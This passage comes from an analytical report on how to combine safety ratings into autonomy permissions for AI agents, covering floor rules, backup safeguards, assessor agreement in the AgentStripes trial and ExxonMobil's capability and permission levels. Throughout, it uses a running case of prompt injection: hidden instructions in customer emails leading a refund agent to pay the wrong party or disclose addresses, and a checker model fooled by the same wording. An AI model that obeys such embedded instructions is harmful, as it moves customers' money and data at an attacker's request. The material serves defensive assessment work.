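The choice of rule also affects what vendors work on. The refund agent from the previous section has the profile (4, 3, 1, 4, 3) and a mean of 3. Suppose the retailer requires a mean of 3.4. The vendor could raise injection resistance from 1 to 3, which might mean redesigning the agent so that it fixes the payee before it opens any email. Or it could raise oversight and reversibility by one level each, perhaps with a better approval screen and a longer cancellation period. Both options reach 3.4, so the vendor will probably choose the second, which is cheaper, and the agent will still follow instructions in strangers' emails. Under the floor rule, only the redesign improves the result, raising it from 1 to 3.

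Giving injection resistance a heavier weight in the average still lets a vendor offset a low rating on it, but the vendor needs higher ratings on other dimensions to do so. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that weights in an average are trade-offs, although people usually read them as measures of importance. If injection resistance has three times the weight of traceability, a vendor can offset one missing level of injection resistance with three extra levels of traceability.

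The handbook covers composite indicators, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combine several measurements into a single number. Researchers in this field call a rule "compensatory" if strength on one measurement can offset weakness on another. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) notes that most existing indicators are compensatory averages, and that critics object to them for this reason.

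A geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, is a partial remedy. The refund agent's geometric mean is 2.70. Raising injection resistance from 1 to 2 would bring it to 3.10, but raising oversight from 3 to 4 would bring it only to 2.86. The OECD expects this rule to give countries more reason to improve their low scores than an ordinary average would. But a high score can still offset a low one, and the result still depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. The handbook considers both kinds of mean unsuitable where a gain on one dimension can't make up for a loss on another.

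*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen methods for measuring national wellbeing, using invented scores from 0 to 1 for ten countries. Country A ranks first by average score, with perfect scores for life expectancy, education and income but only 0.60 for its use of materials. Country B, which has no score below 0.65, ranks first by lowest score. To overtake B on that ranking, country A would have to improve its environmental scores. The review concludes that rules based on the weakest score direct policy towards bottlenecks. That is plausible, but the exercise compares rankings and has no data on how governments respond to them.

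The floor rule also creates poor incentives. While injection resistance is at level 1, the vendor could let containment fall from 4 to 1 without changing the result. A vendor with two dimensions at level 1 gets no credit for raising one until it has also raised the other. Because a single rating decides the result, vendors have a strong reason to dispute that rating or prepare narrowly for its test.

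### Safeguards that back each other up

The series model doesn't fit every pair of dimensions. Suppose the refund agent obeys 10% of hidden instructions, and a second AI model checks each refund before the money leaves and misses 10% of wrongful ones. A wrongful payment now requires both safeguards to fail. If their failures are independent, this happens in

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of cases. Suppose level 2 means a failure rate of up to 10% and level 3 means up to 1%. Both safeguards are at level 2, so the floor rule gives a 2, although together they do as well as a single safeguard at level 3. The rule is too strict here, and it also gives the retailer no reason to add a second safeguard.

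That calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. If the second model is a copy of the first and reads the same email, wording that fools one will often fool the other. A human approver who sees only the agent's summary of the complaint can be misled in a similar way, because a hidden instruction may have shaped the summary.

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a "beta factor", the fraction *β* of each safeguard's failures that disables both at once. If each safeguard fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

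*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 10%, the joint failure rate is 1% if *β* is 0, 1.8% if *β* is 0.1 and about 5% if *β* is 0.5. In the last case, the second safeguard halves the failure rate instead of cutting it tenfold.

The retailer can measure this overlap by giving the checking model only the cases that got past the agent. Suppose the agent obeys one hidden instruction in ten, and the checker misses 10% of all wrongful refunds but 60% of those that fooled the agent. The joint failure rate is then 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. The test needs many successful attacks, though. At this rate, twenty cases will provide only about two, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

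Some sets of dimensions combine both structures. To recover a wrongful payment, the retailer needs an alarm that goes off and a way to reverse the payment, so recovery fails if either one fails. But recovery as a whole backs up prevention. If each of the three parts fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that the retailer loses the money is

0.10 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.90) = 1.9%

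If the alarm misses half of all wrongful payments, the figure rises to 5.5%, and even perfect reversal would lower it only to 5%. Being able to undo actions reliably can't make up for a weak alarm, though good recovery can make up for some weakness in prevention. The retailer could therefore use the lower of its monitoring and reversibility levels as its recovery level, then decide which combinations of prevention and recovery to accept.

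In decision theory, an average requires preferential independence, which roughly means that the trade-off someone would accept between two dimensions doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Refund safeguards don't meet this condition, because faster reversal is worth little until somebody notices the problem. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) reports earlier advice to use non-compensatory rules when the condition fails. That advice rules out a simple average but doesn't show that the minimum should replace it.

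Recovery also has to be possible. If an injected instruction makes the agent reveal a customer's address, being able to reverse payments doesn't help, so the retailer has to rely on prevention. The same two dimensions may therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses for one kind of harm but not for another.

### Many middling dimensions

The floor rule can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent has ten dimensions, each with an independent 5% chance of a failure that would be enough for harm. The chance of at least one failure is

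1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The minimum would be the same if only one dimension had a 5% chance of failure and the other nine were perfect, because it depends on the worst level, not on how many dimensions are at or near it.

This can rank two agents in the wrong order. To illustrate, we can compare the agent above with another that has one weak dimension, assuming level 3 means a failure rate of up to 5% and level 2 means up to 20%.

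| Agent | Failure chances | Floor rule | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling everywhere | Ten at 5% | 3 | 40% |
| One weak dimension | One at 20%, nine at 0.1% | 2 | 20.7% |

The agent with the higher level is about twice as likely to fail.

The idea behind the floor rule has a precedent in agriculture. da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe Liebig's law of the minimum, under which the nutrient in shortest supply limits a crop's growth. Read strictly, the law implies that a crop slightly short of ten nutrients grows as well as a crop equally short of just one. Independent ways of losing money don't follow this law, because each one adds to the risk.

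The review also tests a compromise that averages the minimum and the mean. For the refund agent, this gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The compromise gives the other dimensions some weight, but the result again depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

A better remedy is to raise the minimum ratings as the number of dimensions grows. If the retailer accepts a 5% total chance of failure from ten independent routes, each route can have only about a 0.51% chance. By the rule of three, an assessor would need almost 600 cases without a failure to support that figure for one dimension. A simpler rule could require level 3 on every dimension and level 4 on at least half. This would distinguish an agent with one middling dimension from an agent with ten, but the retailer would have to choose the proportion by judgement.

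Shared causes lower the total risk in a series system, where any one failure is enough to make the whole system fail. If the same rare events cause all ten failures, the total may be nearer 5% than 40%. A retailer that assumes independence will therefore overestimate the risk in a series system, but it will underestimate the risk when safeguards back each other up.

The same issue arises when a company combines several agents. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest risk tier of any agent in it, because a high-risk agent's effects can spread to the others. This rule makes sense when one agent is dangerous, but it gives a system of ten medium-risk agents the same tier as a system with only one.

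### Errors in the ratings

Under a floor rule, one mistakenly low rating can decide the whole result. Suppose an agent's true level is the same on every dimension, and assessors independently underrate each dimension 10% of the time. The chance that the rule gives the agent too little autonomy is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n dimensions, or 41% for five and 65% for ten. Averaging is less sensitive to such errors, because a one-level error on one of five dimensions moves the mean by only 0.2.

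Overrating the weakest dimension is more dangerous than underrating it. If injection resistance is actually at level 1 and everything else is at level 4, the floor rule protects the retailer only if injection resistance is rated correctly. If the assessors overrate it 10% of the time, they will wrongly grant more autonomy 10% of the time, however carefully they rate everything else.

Medical examiners have studied a similar problem. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) analysed the results of 147 students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one separately. Each exam was fairly consistent, with a reliability above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a statistical model to estimate how well the overall pass/fail decisions identified students who truly met all three standards.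 The agreement was only 0.49 on the kappa scale, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The requirement to pass every exam explains only part of this result. Kappa was also low for each exam separately, and it tends to be low when one outcome is rare, as it was here, with only seven students failing any exam. Still, the study shows that three fairly reliable scores can give an unreliable decision when each is reduced to a pass or a fail.

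Retakes made wrongful passes more likely. Heidelberg students could repeat each exam twice, and Möltner and colleagues estimated that about half of those below the standard would eventually pass, assuming they learned nothing between attempts. Vendors can benefit from retakes too. If assessors overrate a weak dimension 10% of the time, a vendor that may submit the same agent three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one rating that is too high. The retailer should therefore reassess an agent only after the vendor has changed something relevant, and should use new test cases.

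Using several assessors can reduce both kinds of error. Naik and colleagues take the median of three judges' ratings for each capability, or the lower rating if only two are usable. The next table shows how different arrangements would perform if each assessor independently made each kind of error 10% of the time.

| Rating used | Good agent held down, 5 dimensions | Good agent held down, 10 dimensions | One weak dimension overrated |
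|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 41% | 65% | 10% |
| Median of three assessors | 13% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Lower of two assessors | 65% | 88% | 1% |

Taking the median of three ratings improves all three figures but costs three times as much. Taking the lower of two ratings protects best against an overrated weakness but holds back most good agents. The retailer could use this stricter method only for injection resistance. With five dimensions, that would raise the chance of holding back a good agent from 41% to 47%, whereas using it on all five would raise it to 65%. All these figures assume that raters make mistakes independently, so using three copies of one AI judge to read the same files may help much less.

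Checking only the dimension that set the result saves money and will catch many underrated dimensions, because an underrated dimension is likely to be the lowest. But it tends to miss overrated weaknesses, which look like strengths. Appeals have the same bias. Naik and colleagues let developers dispute any rating, but developers have little reason to dispute the high ones. Someone should therefore also recheck a random sample of high ratings.

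### Objections and replies

Critics of the floor rule have other complaints, some of which designers can answer by changing how they apply it.

One complaint is that an irrelevant dimension can limit an agent's autonomy. The refund agent doesn't need a sandbox for generated code if it never runs code. The usual reply is an applicability rule, which excludes dimensions that aren't relevant to the agent. In AgentStripes, code isolation applies only to agents that run code, and control of delegation applies only to systems with several agents. A capability that doesn't apply is left out of both the score and the gates. Liu and colleagues also average their risk scores only over the dimensions that apply.

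These exemptions need evidence, because dropping a weak dimension can raise the minimum rating. A vendor with poor code isolation has an incentive to claim that its agent doesn't run code. The framework should tie each exemption to a fact that an assessor can check, such as the list of tools in the release, and end the exemption if that fact changes.

A more serious complaint is that one low rating can stall a useful system. An agent might save the retailer's staff hours of work each day but remain restricted because its documentation is poor. To limit this problem, designers can apply floors only to critical dimensions, as Sure does with those he calls high-risk. In AgentStripes, only nine of the forty capabilities can hold an agent below the level its score supports. Developers can improve the others in any order, and that work still counts because the agent immediately gets the level its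 score supports once they fix the capability holding it back.

It is difficult to decide which dimensions are critical. Naik and colleagues give an example of a failure for each of the nine. For example, a support email tells the agent to refund an order in full, and it does. A customer asks to cancel one order, and the agent cancels every order on the account. A tool error makes the agent retry all night, making tens of thousands of calls to the model. In each example, a single weakness leads to harm, as the series model requires. The choice of critical dimensions also depends on how the agent is used. Naik and colleagues had in mind agents that use tools, receive input they don't control and affect things outside themselves, and they say that a particular deployment needs its own hazard analysis.

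Designers have to write these floors explicitly, because a rule that sounds non-compensatory may still let a severe weakness through. In the wellbeing comparison, country I scored zero for life expectancy, education and income, but still came fifth of ten under a method that compares countries in pairs, because it did so well on the heavily weighted environmental measures. In that method, da Silva Vieira and colleagues set no minimum for the social measures. In another, they set an environmental minimum of 0.2, which excluded country C, the one with the worst environmental scores. They recommend such vetoes for conditions that are truly necessary.

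The last complaint is that the minimum discards a great deal of information, because it doesn't change when any of the higher ratings rises. *A new class of composite indicators* (2022) points out that reducing several measurements to one necessarily loses some information. An average can be just as uninformative as the minimum, as two countries in the OECD handbook's example of a technology index show.

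| | Finland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index, an average | 74 | 70 |
| Lowest indicator | 19 | 21 |
| Patents | 19 | 100 |
| Internet | 86 | 21 |
| University | 100 | 36 |

The two countries have similar average and minimum scores but almost opposite strengths. A government that wanted to improve its position would need to see the separate indicators.

Publishing the profile next to the result answers this objection. Naik and colleagues say that "a bare stripe count is not a result" and require assessors to report the possible range, the strength of the evidence and whether the assessor is independent. For the refund agent, the retailer could publish "P2, limited by injection resistance", followed by all five levels. The vendor would then know what to fix, and staff would notice if containment fell from 4 to 2 while the permission stayed the same.

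Publishing the individual ratings doesn't fix a bad rule for combining them, though. If staff see only the permission when they switch the agent on, the published ratings won't protect them if the average hid a serious weakness.

### A procedure for choosing the rule

The retailer can choose a rule for each use of the agent in six steps, before it sees any vendor's ratings.

1. For each dimension, write a short story in which only that safeguard fails. If the story ends in unacceptable harm, give the dimension a minimum that nothing else can offset. A hidden instruction that causes an unrecoverable bank transfer qualifies. Poor traceability probably doesn't, since missing records don't send money anywhere, although the retailer may want a modest minimum so that it can investigate mistakes.

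2. If another safeguard would prevent the harm, look for causes that could disable both. Test the second safeguard on cases that got past the first. Accept a lower minimum on one dimension only if the other is strong enough and the test supports the combination. Without that evidence, treat the dimensions as if neither backed up the other.

3. Count the independent routes to harm that remain. Decide how much total risk is acceptable and divide it among them, so that a longer list leads to stricter minimums. Where no one can estimate the probabilities, limit how many dimensions may be at the lowest permitted level.

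4. Record when each dimension applies and what evidence would justify an exemption. For dimensions without a plausible route to harm, report the level or use it to compare products, but don't let it restrict the agent's autonomy.

5. Estimate how often rating errors would change the result. Use several assessors for the dimensions with strict minimums, recheck some of the high ratings, and limit repeat submissions. If good agents would still fail too often, improve the tests before lowering the minimums.

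6. Write the decisions as a threshold table, with an extra row for each combination accepted in step 2. If there are no extra rows and every minimum in each row equals that row's number, the retailer can use the floor rule directly. Otherwise it should keep the table. An average can still help to choose between agents that meet all the minimums, provided that it can't raise an agent's permission.

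## Checking the framework: trials and agreement between assessors

So far, only one team has used the retailer's threshold table. If a second team assessed the same refund agent and gave it P3 instead of the first team's P2, the retailer could not tell which permission was right.

A trial on a batch of agents can reveal this problem before any money depends on the levels. It should show whether different assessors give the same agent the same level, and which parts of the framework decide that level, so that the designers know which numbers they have to justify. It should also show whether agents at higher levels fail less often. Agreement alone can't establish this, since assessors could agree on levels that are unrelated to how often the agents fail.

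### Thirty public agents

Naik and colleagues examined other maturity models for agents and found no reports of how well assessors agree on the models' levels, so their own trial of AgentStripes is the best available example.

The sample was 30 public GitHub repositories, each with at least 500 stars, recent activity and an agent that calls tools in a loop. Seven were frameworks or development kits for building agents. The rest were task applications, coding and browser agents, and business agents.

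Automated tools first scanned each repository for facts such as exposed secret keys, and compiled a dossier of up to 90,000 characters of documentation and code. Three language-model judges then read the dossier and rated the agent on all 40 capabilities, quoting the lines that supported each rating. They had to abstain if the answer might be in a file they hadn't seen. The software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited file (99% did) and then turned the ratings into stripes.

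Nobody ran any of the agents, so two stripes was the most that any release could get.

| Result | Releases |
|---|---|
| One stripe | 17 |
| Two stripes | 1 |
| Undetermined, zero or one | 9 |
| Undetermined, one or two | 3 |

The 12 undetermined levels came from gaps in the dossiers. The median agent folder had about 130 text files, and the judges typically saw 11. In 22 cases across 15 repositories, the judges couldn't rate a capability that a gate depends on. In 19 of these, the dossier left out a relevant file, such as the one that sets the limit on steps. In the other three, the dossier included only the first 6,000 characters of the README, the project's introductory document, and the instructions for running the agent came after that.

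Safety was usually the weakness where the judges could give ratings. The safety gate set the level for 20 of the 30 releases, mostly because of poor isolation of generated code or weak control of consequential actions. Nine of the one-stripe results depended on a single low rating, so one mistake by the judges could have changed any of them.

Three of the frameworks failed the safety gate only because they leave a safeguard off by default. LangGraph, for example, provides human approval but doesn't switch it on. A company that enabled it would have a safer deployment than the framework's level suggests, which is another reason for the retailer to rate its own deployment as well as the vendor's release.

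### Which rules decided the levels

Designers choose many of a framework's numbers by judgement. A sensitivity test varies those numbers, recalculates the results and counts how many levels change. The test takes little effort because it reuses the stored ratings.

Naik and colleagues randomly varied the evidence credits, weights and other numbers behind the AgentStripes score 2,000 times. For instance, the credit for documentation varied between 0.35 and 0.65 instead of staying fixed at 0.5. In the median trial, nine releases earned a different number of stripes from their scores, but no trial changed the final level of more than one release. The gates were already holding most releases below the level their scores had earned.

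Changes to the gates had much larger effects. In the next table, an undetermined release counts at the lower end of its range.

| Change | Final levels that moved | Releases at 0, 1 and 2 stripes |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 9, 20, 1 |
| Random changes to the scoring numbers | At most 1 | — |
| Safety gate requires a rating of 1 instead of 2 | 13 | 9, 7, 14 |
| Basics gate requires a rating of 2 instead of 1 | 9 | 18, 11, 1 |
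| Documentation alone no longer passes a gate, except for the agent's purpose | 12 | 21, 9, 0 |
| Gates ignore capabilities that the judges couldn't rate | 11 | 1, 25, 4 |

Loosening the safety threshold by one step raised the number of two-stripe releases from 1 to 14. Changing the weight of injection resistance from 2 to 3 would have made almost no difference in this trial. A design team would therefore do better to debate whether the gate should require "basic" or "adequate" protection than to debate that weight. Naik and colleagues recommend calibrating the gate thresholds first.

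The weights could still matter for agents that qualify for three stripes or more, but no release in the trial could get that far.

The retailer can run the same kind of test on its threshold table by moving each minimum up or down and recalculating every agent's permission. For the refund agent, whose profile is (4, 3, 1, 4, 3), lowering the P3 minimum for injection resistance from 3 to 2 changes nothing, but lowering it to 1 gives the agent P3. If changing one minimum would change many agents' permissions, the retailer needs a particularly good reason for the value it chose.

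A sensitivity test can also show that a rule matters less than its designers think. Telukunta and colleagues rated 35 publicly described company deployments from 0 to 1 on each of their four scales, and combined the ratings as follows:

0.6 × lowest rating + 0.4 × mean rating

All 35 deployments scored below 0.25, which put them in the lowest maturity band. A plain average of 0.18 would also fall in that band, but Telukunta and colleagues say it would have made the deployments look only modestly immature, and they present the result as an argument for giving the weakest rating the most weight. Twenty-eight of the deployments had the same four ratings, three of 0.25 and one of 0, which average 0.19, so they would have been in the lowest band under either rule.

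The ratings largely determined the result, and they came from public material such as case studies and engineering blogs. If a company hadn't published evidence of a safeguard, it got no credit for one. Under AgentStripes, many of these ratings would have been undetermined. Telukunta and colleagues argue that the zeros for groups of interacting agents are unlikely to reflect only a lack of published evidence, because none of the 22 tools they reviewed fully covers that scale. Even if they're right, a framework that puts every deployment in the same band can't help anyone choose between them.

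### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of agents that two assessors put at the same level. But if nearly all agents are at one stripe, two assessors will agree most of the time even if they barely look. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Möltner and colleagues used for medical exams, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each assessor uses each level.

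For example, Naik and colleagues had a second panel of three judges assess all 30 releases from the same dossiers. The first panel put 9, 20 and 1 releases at zero, one and two stripes, and the second put 10, 19 and 1. If both panels had handed out those levels at random, they would have agreed on

(9 × 10 + 20 × 19 + 1 × 1) / 30² = 52%

of releases. They actually agreed on 27 of the 30, or 90%, so

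*κ* = (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79

For the individual ratings, Naik and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle several raters, ordered scales and missing ratings:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. On an ordered scale, ratings of 0 and 3 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Krippendorff considered 0.667 the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. Alpha for two panels excludes any capability that only one of them rated.

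### When the ratings agree and the levels don't

During development, Naik and colleagues changed the software that compiles the dossiers, so for 22 releases they could compare panels that had mostly seen different selections of files.

| | Same dossiers | Mostly different dossiers |
|---|---|---|
| Releases compared | 30 | 22 |
| Alpha for the ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Releases with the same level | 27 | 11 |
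| Kappa for the levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Kappa for whether a panel could rate a gate capability at all | 0.81 | 0.29 |

When the panels used different dossiers, they still gave similar ratings, but their autonomy levels agreed hardly better than chance. The estimate is rough (95% interval for kappa −0.24 to 0.42), but even the upper limit would mean poor agreement.

For example, suppose two panels give identical ratings on 39 of the 40 capabilities, but the second panel can't rate the last one because it hasn't seen the file that limits the agent's steps. Alpha is a perfect 1 because it is calculated without that capability. But the safety gate depends on it, so the first panel might give the agent two stripes while the second has to report a range of one to two, with one as the headline. In the comparison of 22 releases, the panels differed on 219 capability results, and in 116 of those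 only one panel had given a rating.

Even excellent agreement on ratings therefore does not show that a framework's levels are repeatable. A trial needs to measure agreement on the final permission, and each team should gather its own evidence. If both teams receive the same dossier, they will tend to agree where evidence is missing. Some of the 27 matching levels in the AgentStripes trial are zeros that the first panel gave only because of gaps in the dossiers, and the second panel's dossiers had the same gaps.

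The retailer's assessors have no standard dossier and rely on whatever they ask the vendor for. One team might request the overnight alarm logs while another accepts a description of the alarm. To make sure teams work from the same kinds of evidence, each level descriptor should list the documents, logs and access that assessors must obtain before they give a rating.

Agreement also varied widely between capabilities. Alpha within the first panel was below 0.667 for ten of the forty capabilities, three of which can trigger a gate. For one of these three, whether someone else can run the agent, the low alpha overstates the disagreement, because nearly all the ratings were 2, which makes chance agreement very high. The panel never rated this capability low enough to fail the gate.

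For the other two, the judges disagreed about the decision that matters, which is whether a rating is too low to pass.

| Gate capability | Chance that a second judge confirms a failing rating |
|---|---|
| Reporting failures | 25% |
| Keeping outside content separate from instructions | 42% |
| Controlling consequential actions | 82% |
| Isolating generated code | 88% |

This is a problem for the retailer, because the second row is the closest to injection resistance, the dimension that limits its refund agent's autonomy. Assessors probably can't settle that rating by reading the code alone. They should disagree less if they run a test and count the wrongful payments.

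### Limits of the AgentStripes trial

Naik and colleagues revised their software three times, and then the rules, after seeing results from these repositories. Under the earlier rules, the same ratings put no releases at zero stripes, 26 at one and four at two. The results differ mainly because of how the new rules treat capabilities that the judges couldn't rate. That treatment is sensible, but a framework adjusted to fit 30 agents needs a trial on agents that weren't used to adjust it. Naik and colleagues say this too, and plan to test the next version on a new sample.

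All five authors are affiliated with Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru. They designed the model and also ran the trial, which used no human raters. Their software confirmed that the quoted lines exist, but nobody has checked whether those lines support the ratings.

The judges in the reported results were all Claude models working from one prompt, so they may share blind spots. Telukunta and colleagues ran into this problem when they used language models to sort 363 reports of possible agent failures. When they gave one model two versions of the instructions, kappa was 0.83. When they gave the original instructions to a model from another company, kappa fell to 0.64 and disagreements doubled from 16 to 32. Settling those disagreements added 13 incidents that the first process had excluded, though they later removed one, leaving 62 in the collection. Sorting incidents isn't the same as rating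 agents, but a trial that uses AI judges should include models from at least two developers and some human assessors.

There is also some doubt about what the AgentStripes score measures. Releases scored higher when the judges could rate more of their capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The trial can't show whether this is because well-organised teams build better agents or because they write code and documentation that fit neatly into a dossier.

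### Evidence for other frameworks

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes CLEAR, a weighted average of five measures: cost, latency (response time), efficacy (how well the agent completes its tasks), assurance (security and compliance with policy) and reliability over repeated runs. The paper tests whether this combined score reflects agents' readiness. Six agents attempted 300 business tasks. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments then each reviewed results on 40 tasks and rated how ready the agents were on a five-point scale. The CLEAR score had a correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.41 for efficacy alone.

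According to the abstract, CLEAR predicts "production success", but the study measured only expert opinion. The experts valued reliability most, followed by compliance and cost, so a score that includes all three should match their views better than one that includes none. The six agents also varied little in efficacy (69% to 74%) but widely in cost per task ($0.27 to $5.12), so efficacy was unlikely to track the experts' views closely.

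Mehta doesn't specify whether the correlation of 0.41 is across agents, experts or tasks. With the reported *p*-value of 0.03, it would normally come from about 28 data points, which doesn't match the six agents, the 15 experts or the 40 tasks. Some of the efficacy results are also inconsistent. The overall figures are 72.3% for an agent based on GPT-4 and 70.3% for one tuned to the business tasks. But averaging the results for the six types of task, weighted by the number of tasks in each, gives 70.5% and 73.4%, which reverses their order.

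Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that an average is a safe basis for permissions. Mehta notes that a single unauthorised disclosure can cancel out otherwise perfect performance, but with equal weights, assurance makes up only a fifth of the score. The tuned agent resisted injected instructions best, but 8% of attacks on it still succeeded. If the retailer faced ten attempts a month, almost one a month would succeed on average.

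*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) links governance levels to incidents directly, but only in a simulation. Its model rates an organisation's governance on five levels across twelve domains. In 750 simulated runs covering five business scenarios, organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1.

This figure can't be used to predict what would happen in real companies, because any such simulation has to assume how governance affects incidents. If a programmer assumes that each level halves the incident rate, level 5 will have about 94% fewer incidents than level 1, whatever happens in practice. Acharya also reports highly significant differences between levels, but in a simulation, more runs can make almost any built-in difference significant. The simulation may help to show what the model implies, but it doesn't validate the levels.

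### Testing levels against failures

None of the papers and policies behind the frameworks discussed so far reports a link between a system's level and real incidents. Naik and colleagues say that any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures would be unsupported until they complete a further study.

Naik and colleagues have published a plan for that study. Independent assessors would rate a new sample of agents under rules fixed in advance. Each agent would be rated by at least two human experts, and the AI judges would come from at least two providers. Other testers, who don't know the agents' levels, would then attack the agents and disrupt their tools and network connections. Naik and colleagues predict that agents with higher scores will fail less often under disruption. They also predict that agents held back by the safety gate will break rules more often under attack than agents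 with similar scores that passed it. The second prediction is more useful for setting permissions because it tests whether the gate detects a danger that the score misses.

A convincing test would need many more agents than the first trial had. The weakest relationship between score and failure rate that would count as support is a rank correlation of magnitude 0.3. A study needs about 85 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. With 30 agents, the chance is only about 36%.

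The retailer could start smaller by running all its candidate agents through the same hidden attacks in a test environment and checking whether agents with higher ratings make fewer wrongful payments. These attacks must differ from the ones used to set the ratings, because otherwise the comparison would only show that the agents get similar results when they repeat a test.

Incident records from live use are harder to interpret, because the level affects what the agent is allowed to do. An agent at P3 might issue thousands of refunds without approval, while one at P1 only looks up orders. The P3 agent could easily cause more incidents even if its safeguards were much better. The retailer should record each agent's profile, permission, number of actions and incidents, and compare failure rates only among agents that do similar work with the same permission.

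## Granting, limiting and withdrawing autonomy

Under the retailer's threshold table, its refund agent qualifies for P2, which lets it prepare refunds for a clerk to approve. This takes effect only once someone configures the payment system to match. Someone must also be responsible for the permission and withdraw it if the facts it was based on change.

### Capability as a ceiling

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the two scales ExxonMobil uses to decide how much its own agents may do. Autonomous capability levels (C1 to C5) describe what a system is technically able to do, and allowed autonomy levels (A1 to A5) describe how much autonomy it is permitted. Each capability level has a maximum allowed autonomy level.

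| Capability | What the system can do | Highest permission | What that permission allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Return a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | A1 | Single bounded tasks, each started by a person |
| C2 | Reason well enough to help with a decision | A2 | Advice only; people carry out every action |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | A3 | Actions under supervision |
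| C4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | A4 | Work towards a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| C5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | A5 | Decisions and actions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers assess the capability level first, which gives them the highest permission they may consider. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company doesn't deploy the system, and its developers have to redesign it. For a system with capability level *c* in use *u*, the permission is

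*a* = the largest *k* ≤ *c* for which the risk of A*k* in use *u* is acceptable

A high safeguard rating, such as one for injection resistance, is a reason to trust an agent with more autonomy, whereas a high capability rating shows only that the agent could use it. If the retailer switches to a more capable model, the ceiling may rise, but the switch doesn't show whether refunds are any safer.

The decision therefore depends mostly on the risk question. ExxonMobil answers it with a questionnaire and trained advisers, as part of a review process it had already used for two years on other AI systems. Zheng and colleagues suggest that other companies use their own risk process or create one. A threshold table could help, because it sets in advance what counts as acceptable. Without something like it, two reviewers could settle on different autonomy levels for the same system. Zheng and colleagues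 leave how much such judgements vary to future work.

ExxonMobil's A3 level also includes both agents that need approval and agents that can act alone, the distinction that matters most for refunds. An A3 agent must get approval for its actions, be able to reverse them, or have some other mitigation in place. One A3 refund agent might wait for a clerk every time, while another issues vouchers without approval because the retailer can cancel them. The retailer's own scale rates the first agent P2 and the second P3. A company that adopts ExxonMobil's levels should record which condition each A3 agent relies on.

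### ExxonMobil's data engineering agent

One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs missing data in a platform that takes in live sensor readings from drilling. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent assigns one specialised agent to find the gaps, another to read the job logs for the cause, and a third to start a repair job.

Each specialised agent is at C3 on its own, but the system is at C4 because the agents together break a goal into steps and complete them. It does not reach C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself or adapt. The highest permission available was therefore A4, which would let the system repair data without anyone approving the steps.

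ExxonMobil decided against A4 because repairs can involve a backfill, a job that loads missing records. A badly run backfill can corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power. At A3, a person watches the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues argue that A3 is justified because people can check the output against an independent record, each specialised agent takes only three or four reasoning steps, and repairs are reversible. The system also passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how many times it can loop, and keeps records that nobody can alter.

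The argument from reversibility is incomplete, because staff can reverse silent errors only after someone notices them, and other systems may have used the bad data by then. The safety of A3 depends on how quickly people compare the repaired data with the independent record, and Zheng and colleagues give no figure for how long this takes.

ExxonMobil could also run the same system at A2, where the system would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. The company could start at A2, move up to A3 once it had better ways to undo repairs, and drop back to A2 if conditions changed. Neither move would require a new capability assessment, because the system's abilities would stay the same.

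A second ExxonMobil system stays at A2 although its capability, C3, would allow A3. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. They have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and if they install the wrong equipment in a well, they can't undo it. Both systems are one level below their ceiling, but Zheng and colleagues don't treat that as a rule. A system can run at its ceiling if the company understands and manages the risks.

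### A permission for each kind of action

ExxonMobil gives each system one level, though Zheng and colleagues expect that individual workflows in the second system may move up a level separately. A single level for the refund agent would be either too strict for looking up orders or too loose for bank transfers.

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises for the training organisation SANS, sets a level for each kind of action. It was written for security teams but applies easily to refunds. At the lowest level, Manual, a person does all the work. At Advisory, the AI recommends and a person acts. At Supervised, the AI acts once a person approves. At Conditional, it acts within set limits and people handle the exceptions. At Independent, it acts alone and people audit it afterwards. Supervised and Conditional correspond closely to P2 and P3. Zeltser considers the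 step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because the AI can then act without anyone's approval.

His five kinds of action differ in what a mistake could cost. For the refund agent, the levels might look like this, with invented choices:

| Kind of action | What a mistake can do | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Expose data, though the data stays the same | Look up an order | Independent |
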